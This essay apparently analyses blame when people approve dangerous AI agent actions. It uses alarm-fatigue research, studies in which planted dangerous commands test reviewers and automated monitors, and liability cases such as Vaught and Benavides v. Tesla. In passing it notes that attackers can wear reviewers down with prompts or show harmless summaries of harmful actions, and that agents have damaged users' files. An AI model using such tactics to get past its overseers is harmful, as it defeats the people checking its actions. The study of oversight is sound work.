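In the worked case, each flag takes 5 minutes to check. If the reviewer's time costs $120 an hour, a check costs $10. The probability of a real danger is 1% and the loss is $50,000, so the expected loss from approving a flagged item unchecked is $500, or 50 times the cost of a check. If the probability is 0.5%, the bottom of the estimated range, the expected loss is $250. Checking would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than 1 flag in 5,000 was a real danger, since $10 is 1/5,000 of $50,000.

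So the reviewer can't defend the approval by pointing out that 99 flags in 100 are false. A nurse couldn't defend ignoring a bradycardia alarm that way either. Even if only 3% of these alarms are correct, each one means a 3% chance that a patient's heart has slowed dangerously, and walking to the bedside is little effort compared with that risk.

In this rule, L should be the loss that people could have expected before the incident. If a dangerous flag usually costs $500 to put right and this one happened to cost $50,000, the expected loss per flag was nearer $5, and a $10 check may not have been worth making. The value of a check also depends on how often it works. If a proper check catches only half of the real dangers, its value in this case falls from $500 to $250 per flag, which is still more than the $10 it costs.

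A bigger difficulty is that the rule applies to each flag separately, so it can require more checks than one reviewer has time for. If a hundred flags each merit a 5-minute check, the checks take 8 hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer who did nothing else in an eight-hour day could properly check 96 flags at most. If lunch, meetings and questions from colleagues leave six hours for checking, the number falls to 72.

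The same rule applies to the deployer. If 28 flags a day go unchecked, the expected loss is 28 × $500, or $14,000 a day. A second reviewer could check them in 2 hours and 20 minutes, at a cost of $280. A manager who knew these figures and still assigned all 100 flags to one person made a far more expensive mistake than the reviewer did, and repeated it every day. Much of the fault therefore shifts to whoever set the workload.

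Six hours shared equally among 100 flags gives each one 3 minutes and 36 seconds, but the reviewer spent only 82 seconds on the 61st. The reviewer had logged in at about 9:00 and reached that flag at about 14:05. Sixty proper checks take five hours, so the reviewer could have checked all the earlier flags properly only by working without a break. An investigator should look at the times for those 60 flags. If they average five minutes, the reviewer was conscientious, had skipped lunch and was running out of time. If the log shows 59 approvals of a few seconds each and a long gap, the workload explains much less of the short check on the 61st.

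The reviewer could also choose which flags to rush. Suppose that 20 of the 100 daily flags concern deletions, and that 4% of these are real dangers, against 0.25% of the other 80. That still makes an average of one real danger per 100 flags, but an unchecked deletion now has an expected loss of $2,000, and any other unchecked flag $125. Checking the 20 deletions properly takes 100 minutes, so the reviewer had time for all of them even on a bad day. If the reviewer knew that deletions were riskier, rushing the 61st flag is hard to excuse. If the screen showed all 100 flags in the same yellow box and nobody had told the reviewer that deletions were riskier, the fault lies mostly with the people who knew.

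### How many warnings one person can handle

Control-room operators in oil refineries and chemical plants face the same problem, and there are published benchmarks for how many alarms they should get. This weakens any claim by a deployer that nobody could have known that 100 flags was too many. The two main documents are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their benchmarks. In normal operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes. About two in that time is below standard, and more than two is poor. An operator needs about ten minutes, on average, to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the readings recover.

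The magazine Chemical Engineering gives the most that an operator can manage over the long term as 12 alarms an hour. It adds that these targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write the documents, so they are closer to informed custom than to experimental results. (The benchmarks in the IChemE summary come from the third edition of EEMUA 191, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth.)

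The reviewer in the worked case gets 100 flags in eight hours, or 12.5 an hour, which is slightly above the maximum and about twice the target. At the target rate, the reviewer would get 48 flags a day, which would take four hours to check and leave time for the difficult ones. The IChemE Safety Centre says that other industries need to adjust the figures to their own work, so a deployer doesn't break any rule by exceeding them. But a careful company could have found a reasonable starting point in these figures in 2021.

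Averages can hide short bursts of warnings. The standards define an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than an operator can handle, for example more than ten in ten minutes. An agent working through a list of similar tasks could easily produce 30 flags in ten minutes and then none for an hour, so an investigator should count the flags in the minutes around the incident as well as the daily total.

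Official investigators have treated alarm design as a cause of accidents in its own right. On 22 January 2018, a gas well in Oklahoma blew out and the fire killed five workers. According to the consultancy exida, the contributing factors identified by the US Chemical Safety Board included that there was no policy for deciding which alarms the rig needed and that its alarms did not adjust to the stage of the work. The companies were responsible for those decisions, and the crew on shift could hardly have made them during the emergency.

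### What happens when an organisation cuts its alarms

If a deployer could easily have sent fewer warnings, its failure to do so counts against it. Some hospitals have reduced theirs. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) describes an American children's unit that adjusted its alarm limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by as much as 43%, and the unit reported no loss of safety. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives a second-hand account of another hospital, whose system had been sending doctors an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, the number of alerts fell by 75% and doctors accepted the system more readily.

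Setting alarm limits for each patient individually doesn't always reduce alarms; they increased in one of the nine studies that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed. The studies also rarely measured whether patients did better, and an October 2026 review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found little direct evidence that managing alarms improves safety. A claimant could use this research to show that a deployer had practical ways to reduce false warnings, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that fewer warnings would have prevented a particular accident.

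A deployer can also cut too many warnings. In the worked case, a flag is worth checking if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a real danger, so the deployer should remove a kind of flag only if its precision is below that. Even if a kind of flag had never been right, the deployer would need about 15,000 examples to be 95% confident that the true rate was under 1 in 5,000. At 100 flags a day, that would take 150 working days, even if every flag were of that kind. Until then, the defensible ways to relieve the reviewer are to hire a second one or to build a monitor with fewer false alarms. Vendors may also have legal reasons to leave the extra warnings in.

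## Judging the person who approved or overrode

The reviewer in the worked case should have checked the 61st flag properly, because the check cost $10 and the expected loss was $500. But most people in the same position might have approved it too. An employer deciding whether to discipline the reviewer needs to know how an ordinary, careful person behaves after 60 similar decisions. Psychologists began measuring this decades before AI agents existed.

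### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means that people check an automated system less carefully once they have found it reliable. Someone who reviews an agent's actions can also suffer from alarm fatigue, because the agent is nearly always right and the monitor's flags are nearly always false alarms, so "approve" is nearly always the correct answer.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with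 constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing the system's failures. But when monitoring the system was their only task, people noticed its failures very well, whether or not its reliability varied.

The last result matters most for blame. A reviewer who answers flags between customer calls is in the same position as the people who were also steering, and a manager who added the calls affected how well the reviewer could check the flags.

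*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions about another six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
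|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They made mistakes by following it even though they didn't believe it was infallible. An employer therefore proves very little by producing a form on which the reviewer acknowledged that "AI can make mistakes."

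The students with the aid also did better overall. Relying on a good system is usually sensible, and some of the resulting errors are to be expected from a policy that works most of the time.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, appears when other tasks compete for attention, and doesn't go away with practice. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent people from missing events or following bad advice. That is slightly too pessimistic about bad advice. In a follow-up that compared pairs with people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed. The training didn't reduce the number of events they missed, and pairs missed as many as individuals.

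So in the worked case, the reviewer's training would count against them if the agent's summary described a harmless clean-up but the command on the screen was plainly something else. Their training would count for much less if nothing on the screen looked unusual.

### How people check AI agents

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned the programmers that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer who says "I was sure it was fine" is probably telling the truth, but the statement is poor evidence that the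 reviewer checked.

Programming skill seemed to help people resolve the hidden defects. Beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an employer who picks a reviewer because they use agents all day may be picking for the wrong quality.

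In the study, programmers typed nothing for 62% of the time when they resolved a defect, against 43% when they missed it. An investigator who treats clicks and keystrokes in an activity log as signs of diligence could therefore judge the more successful reviews to be the less diligent ones. Time spent was more informative. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

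Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test, published in support of a product decision. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and let through six that testers had refused.

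Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

The 13.6% probably understates how well people protect their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were wiped. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a result that made manual approval look bad. In its earlier, more cautious account of the automated check, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and said that using it in place of a person who carefully reviews every action was "arguably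 a regression".

Even with those limits, the study makes it hard to argue that approving a dangerous command after dozens of safe ones shows unusual carelessness. The 5% figure doesn't apply directly to the worked case, because that reviewer's whole job was to check actions that a monitor had already marked as suspicious.

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic says users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it gave earlier, but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The company takes this as a sign that people click through prompts by reflex. It may be right, but a high approval rate alone can't show carelessness, and people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, warns against the opposite mistake of treating repeated approvals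 as evidence of trust, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving.

An approval count can also miss the checking that people do in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An investigator should count the interruptions before calling such a user inattentive. The same document reports Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may wear reviewers down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A reviewer who approved a harmful action because of these tactics would be partly a victim of the attack.

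People without a software background distinguish between requests, though loosely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of them unrequested. The 34 people who had to approve every action approved 96 of 238 unrequested ones, or 40%. They approved 88% of the calls to an airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

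Another group in the experiment set standing rules first and then saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that reviewers who see fewer prompts will automatically be more careful.

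### Would a colleague have done the same?

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents, popularised the substitution test for these cases and credited it to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines a colleague with similar training, experience and motives in the same situation, with only the information available at the time, and asks whether that colleague would have made the same mistake. If the answer is probably yes, punishing the individual is unfair, and also useless because the next person will make the same mistake.

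David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who wrote about fair discipline in hospitals, sorted conduct by what the person was aware of. An error is doing something unintended. At-risk behaviour is choosing a shortcut without seeing the danger, or while wrongly thinking it justified. Recklessness is taking a risk that the person knows is serious and unjustified. The same log entry in the worked case could record any of these.

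| Marx's category | What the reviewer may have done | Evidence that would support it | Marx's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Misread the name of a live database as that of a test database | Similar names on the screen; a normal pace on earlier flags | Console the reviewer |
| Risky habit | Approved clean-up commands after a glance, as usual | Many quick approvals of similar commands, with no harm and no complaint from managers | Coach the reviewer and remove the reasons for the habit |
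| Recklessness | Saw that the command would delete live records and approved it to clear the queue | A message saying so, or a recent warning about that very command | Punish |

The substitution test excuses a bad practice once everyone has adopted it. If all the reviewers in an office approve deletions without reading them, each of them passes. Marx's scheme handles this better because it still calls for a response to a shared habit, but directs it at the whole office. Similarly, American negligence law treats common practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a court can still find that a whole trade has been careless.

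Managers who apply the test from memory also tend to overrate themselves. They know that the 61st command destroyed customer records, so the danger looks obvious to them. A fairer method is to give several comparable reviewers the same queue, with the same screens and interruptions, without telling them which item matters. If ten people worked through the first 61 flags and eight approved the deletion, that would support the reviewer's defence, although with only ten people, the true share of comparable reviewers who would approve it could be from about 44% to 97%.

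Airports collect such comparisons before anything goes wrong. X-ray software occasionally adds the image of a knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener that it was a test and whether they caught it. This gives the airport a record of how often each screener detects threats under real working conditions.

A deployer can do the same with agent approvals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known-bad outputs or replays of near misses to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch, how much time they spend, and how many actions they approve per hour. The test actions must not run even if someone approves them.

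In the worked case, suppose the deployer had planted a dangerous deletion in this reviewer's queue, and in colleagues' similar queues, every morning and every afternoon for 50 days. If everyone caught about 70% in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, four colleagues in five would probably have missed a deletion at 14:05. The reviewer would pass the substitution test, and the deployer would have had 50 days of evidence that afternoon checks weren't working. If colleagues caught 65% in the afternoon and this reviewer caught 20%, the problem would be specific to this reviewer, though the cause might be poor training or eyesight rather than indifference.

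The deployer has to run enough tests to tell carelessness from bad luck. If careful reviewers catch half of the planted commands, each has about a 3% chance of missing five in a row, and in a team of 20 there is a 47% chance that at least one will.

The planted commands must also be about as hard to spot as the real one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that programmers resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a reviewer's score could depend heavily on the test. Planting also makes dangerous commands more common. Adding one to a queue that normally contains one doubles the number, and reviewers who know about the tests may look harder. The results will then slightly overstate how well reviewers do in normal work.

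The evidence that such tests keep people alert for long is weaker. The same programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people. The programmers' overall results rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier code had done, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

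### RaDonda Vaught and the drug cabinet

The best-known prosecution over an override followed a death in a hospital. On 26 December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville prescribed the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, instead took vecuronium from an electronic drug cabinet and injected it. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

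The hospital's records show that the order for Versed entered the system at 14:47 and that a pharmacist approved it at 14:49. At 14:59 Vaught used the override to withdraw vecuronium, which nobody had ordered. A reader of those entries would conclude that the right drug had been available without an override for ten minutes, and that she bypassed the safeguard for no reason.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* explains why Vaught used the override. She typed "VE" for Versed into the cabinet's search box and found nothing, because the cabinet was searching by generic name, which for Versed is midazolam. She then used the override, which opened a much longer list of drugs, typed "VE" again and took the first result. She was also training a new nurse and was on her way to another job in the emergency department.

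Prosecutors called the override reckless. According to court documents cited by Advisory Board (2022), a healthcare research firm, Vaught bypassed at least five warnings that she was withdrawing a paralysing drug and overlooked another on the bottle cap. But the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, working from a federal inspection report, describes one red box, which appeared because she had used the override and stated that the drug should have an urgent order. If nurses saw that warning whenever they used the override, it gave Vaught almost no information about which drug she was holding. An investigator would need to replay the cabinet's screens to find out which description is right.

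The defence argued that overrides were routine. Vaught told the state nursing board that "overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day", because a new records system was causing delays. According to LAist, she said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. A former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution supported her account, testifying that all the hospital's nurses were having delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*.

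Other testimony weakened that defence. According to a case summary by the University of Florida (2022), the hospital's medication safety officer said the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. But nurses who had spent months using overrides wouldn't necessarily have stopped as soon as the cabinets worked again. The hospital could have shown how common overrides were by publishing its cabinet logs, but it has never confirmed or denied that they were widespread.

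On 25 March 2022 the jury convicted Vaught of gross neglect of an impaired adult and of negligent homicide, a lesser offence than the reckless homicide that prosecutors had charged. In Tennessee, recklessness requires that a person was aware of a serious risk and ignored it, while criminal negligence requires only that they should have been aware of it. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had already lost her job and her nursing licence. (She now gives talks to hospital groups about the error, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.)

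The substitution test gives different results for different parts of what Vaught did. Many of her colleagues would have used the override, so it was weak evidence of recklessness, even though the log recorded it best. The case against her is stronger on what she did afterwards. She turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but never read the name on the front. She noticed the drug was a powder but didn't realise that Versed comes only as a liquid. She then left the patient without watching for a reaction. Reading the label is a basic check that didn't depend on the cabinet, and she had time to do it.

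The Institute for Safe Medication Practices says that other staff had overlooked or misunderstood the same warning on the cap in earlier accidents, and that the same kind of error could happen in any hospital. Not reading the label looks like an error in Marx's sense. Leaving the patient may have been a risky habit, since the hospital's policy didn't say how to monitor someone after such an injection. Marx's scheme would therefore have led to coaching and perhaps removal from that work, but probably not prosecution.

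Vanderbilt received no punishment for the error. A state investigator testified that the health department had believed the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but her own inquiry had looked only at Vaught. The law required the hospital to report the error to regulators, but it did not, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes.

### The nearest human

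Vaught's lawyer argued that she was a scapegoat for the hospital. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a similar pattern in accidents with automated systems a "moral crumple zone". A human operator with limited control over the system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Her 2019 paper used the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as examples.

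Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the idea to a person who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals a day. That leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. If proper review takes five minutes, the reviewer can't control most of what they approve, even though their name will be on every approval.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, extended the criticism to the law in a 2022 study of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make flawed systems look respectable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, before putting the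 algorithm into use.

The experiments support much of this. A rule that merely requires a human to click "approve" would have stopped about one dangerous command in seven in Anthropic's study. But oversight did not always fail. Advanced programmers resolved more than half of the hidden defects when they could test the code and take their time, and people in the 1993 simulator did well when monitoring was their only task. Agencies could produce the evidence Green asks for by planting test warnings.

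Anyone who made a bad decision while using a computer can also claim to have been in a moral crumple zone, set up by the system to take the blame. Whether they are right depends on how much control they had, which can vary within one case. The cabinet searched by generic name unless the user changed an on-screen setting that a hurried nurse could easily overlook, but whether Vaught read the vial was entirely up to her.

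### People who switch the checks off

Some people do act recklessly, and a fair test has to be able to identify them. An engineer might turn off every permission prompt on a live customer database because the prompts are annoying, a week after a colleague lost data by doing the same. Research on attention doesn't excuse this, because the engineer made one deliberate choice in advance, with time to think, rather than responding to a 61st flag while tired or distracted.

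Logs are better evidence about someone who turned off approval prompts than about someone who approved in a hurry. The software can record when the setting was changed and on which system, and messages may show what the person knew. Claude Code's setting for skipping all prompts has the word "dangerously" in its name, so a user can hardly claim not to have been warned of a risk. A participant in the interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment admitted approving without checking: "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good".

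Still, switching off a check is too common to prove recklessness by itself. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have skipped permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" sees a routine command, but the harmful code may be in the script it runs.

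Many of those 80 users were probably working on projects they could restore from a backup. Skipping prompts is a reasonable way to save time on a disposable copy, but not on the only copy of somebody else's records. Before calling a person reckless, an investigator should be able to show that the person knew what the agent could reach, knew that the loss would be serious and hard to reverse, and had a workable safer option.

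The last condition has become easier to meet. When users could choose only between hundreds of prompts and none, exhaustion was a fair explanation for choosing none. Since August 2026, Claude Code has run its automated check by default for new sessions on several plans, with few interruptions. A user on one of those plans who turns it off on a live system therefore needs a better reason. On company accounts, though, an administrator can disable the automated check for everyone. An engineer who then skips the prompts has still made a bad choice, but the administrator had already removed one of the alternatives.

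## Judging those who designed and deployed the system

When an engineer skips every permission prompt because an administrator has disabled the automated check, both have made bad choices, and so did whoever at the developer earlier decided that the software would allow them. American courts have seen similar cases involving tyres, cars and machine tools, whose makers often respond to an injury claim by pointing to a warning that the user ignored. Product liability law determines when that defence succeeds. The rules vary by state, and courts have only begun to apply them to AI.

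### When a warning protects the maker

A claimant can argue that the design itself was defective. In many states this means showing a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger. In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.* (2010), a driver had turned to quiet the children in the back of a Ford Bronco II, which left the road and rolled over, badly injuring one of them. The South Carolina Supreme Court required the claimant to show a feasible alternative, and found that evidence about a different suspension was enough for a jury to consider. The driver's inattention didn't end the case against Ford. (Ford got a new trial, partly because the jury had heard evidence of what it learned after building the car.)

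Florida also lets a claimant show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

Failure to warn is a separate claim, and a warning can be inadequate even if it is accurate. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), a woman had a stroke after taking a contraceptive pill. The maker had warned in its booklet that blood clots could form in the brain and threaten life, but it didn't use the word "stroke". Massachusetts's highest court held that a jury could find this warning inadequate. A permission prompt that shows a command but not its effect has a similar weakness.

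For a long time a good warning could also excuse a poor design. Under a 1965 comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a seller may assume that people will read and heed a warning, and a product that is safe if they do is not defective. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, rejects this: a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of the product must do so rather than leave a significant part of that risk to a warning.

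The Texas Supreme Court followed the newer rule the same year, in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, had put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and it exploded. The label on the tyre warned against this, with a picture of an explosion throwing a worker into the air. Goodrich lost anyway, because it could have used a stronger bead, the wire loop that holds a tyre to its wheel. A jury may still count the warning as one factor in judging the design.

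In a warning case the claimant must also prove that a better warning would have changed what happened. Many states help by presuming that people would have heeded an adequate warning, as New Jersey's Supreme Court did in the asbestos case *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993). The maker can rebut the presumption with evidence that this person would have ignored the warning. Florida law is harder on claimants. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) collects cases under which someone who never read a warning generally can't complain about its wording, unless they didn't read it because of the maker's own fault.

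Makers must also plan for foreseeable misuse. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 mph, and one of its tyres, which was unsafe at that speed, came apart. A federal appeals court upheld the judgment against Ford and Goodyear. Ford had marketed the car for its performance, so it should have expected some buyers to drive it that fast and warned them properly. Florida's courts, however, say that a manufacturer is not liable for every foreseeable accident.

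In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected a burned worker's argument that the label on a propane cylinder should have said more, reasoning that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item." A vendor can cite *Cotton* to justify removing low-value alerts. Many vendors will probably still keep them, because an injured person can easily point to a missing warning but will struggle to prove that the twentieth warning made people overlook the third.

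### *Benavides v. Tesla*

George McGee had received an unusual number of warnings before he drove through a Key Largo intersection while reaching for his phone. In the three months he had owned his Tesla, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which it withdrew Autopilot because he was inattentive. He got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Before the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, he had received one strikeout and five audible warnings on that drive, and was one chime away from another strikeout.

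The strikeouts are evidence against both McGee and Tesla. McGee must have known that the car was warning him to pay attention, but Tesla had a record showing that its warnings weren't changing his behaviour.

The judge's order and Tesla (2025), which asked the judge to overturn the verdict, differ on how many alerts McGee received before the crash. The order describes a visual alert 66 seconds before impact, telling him that the cruise control would not brake because he was pressing the accelerator. It says he received no other alert, though a footnote mentions one more, when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the final 75 seconds, some of which may have come in the nine seconds before the order's count begins. Either way, the car gave no warning about the stop sign, the end of the road or the parked Chevrolet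 Tahoe, all of which it had detected.

McGee could have seen them without an alert. He admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew that stopping at the sign was his job. Fortune (2025) reports that, as the trial opened, Tesla said it expected drivers to follow the warnings in the car and the manual. In a later motion, Tesla called McGee the sole cause of the crash.

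The claimants, Benavides Leon's family and Angulo, answered that the driver's inattention was the predictable result of a system that made drivers complacent. They proposed three design changes.

| Proposed change | The claimants' evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Autopilot from running on roads it wasn't designed for ("geofencing") | The manual said to use its steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it elsewhere; Cadillac's system already had geofencing | More than 70 models offered driver assistance, and the Cadillac, a hands-free system, was the only one with geofencing |
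| Monitor drivers better, with a camera or longer lockouts | The 23 strikeouts, and how easily McGee cleared them | Only four cars used such cameras, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| Warn or brake for obstacles outside the lane | The car had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian | No 2019 car could have avoided the crash; extra alerts and braking would cause other accidents and teach drivers to ignore warnings |

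Tesla's point about McGee's hands is weaker than it looks, because the monitor treated hands on the wheel as a sign of attention and he satisfied it while looking at the floor. Tesla had a stronger argument about emergency braking. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the maker built it, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that a car braking for a nonexistent obstacle could be hit from behind.

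Causation was the hardest part of the claimants' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. One of them, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. Tesla had a survey from Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Cummings thought that the Autopilot suspension Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day.

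In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom sent the design and warning claims to a jury. She wrote that an injury can have several legal causes, so McGee's fault didn't rule out Tesla's. She also rejected Tesla's argument that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. In her view, the question was whether everyone knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot", and a driver can accept responsibility for a car while still expecting the system to steer around obstacles.

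*Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the website CarComplaints, says the judge considered the manual's warnings to be more like "instructions". But the manual explicitly warned that misuse could kill, so "instructions" better describes the messages on the car's display, which told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

The judge dismissed two other claims. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, says the misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the two victims no direct duty of that kind.

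On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee, who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* reports compensatory awards of $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's share of these was $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Punitive damages therefore made up more than four-fifths of the roughly $243 million total against Tesla, and the 33% share affected only the rest.

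In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to the Insurance Journal, she said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief on 9 July and afterwards listed the case as pending. The attorneys general of the three states also filed a brief that day. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

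The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, noting that Tesla had followed industry practice and repeatedly warned against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation argues less convincingly that Tesla doesn't deserve punishment because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The jury's percentages compare Tesla's fault with McGee's but don't measure how bad Tesla's conduct was, and a company can be reckless even if a driver was more so.

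### The trials that Tesla won

Insurance Journal also wrote that earlier lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features had ended without a trial, but Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

In 2019, Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a kerb on a Los Angeles city street with Autopilot on, and the airbag broke her jaw. In April 2023 a jury awarded her nothing. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers the car couldn't drive itself, and that they blamed the crash on her distraction.

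The other case, *Molander v. Tesla*, concerned a Model 3 that left a highway east of Los Angeles in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. The crash killed the driver, Micah Lee, and seriously injured his two passengers, who said a fault had made the car veer. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury found, nine to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect.

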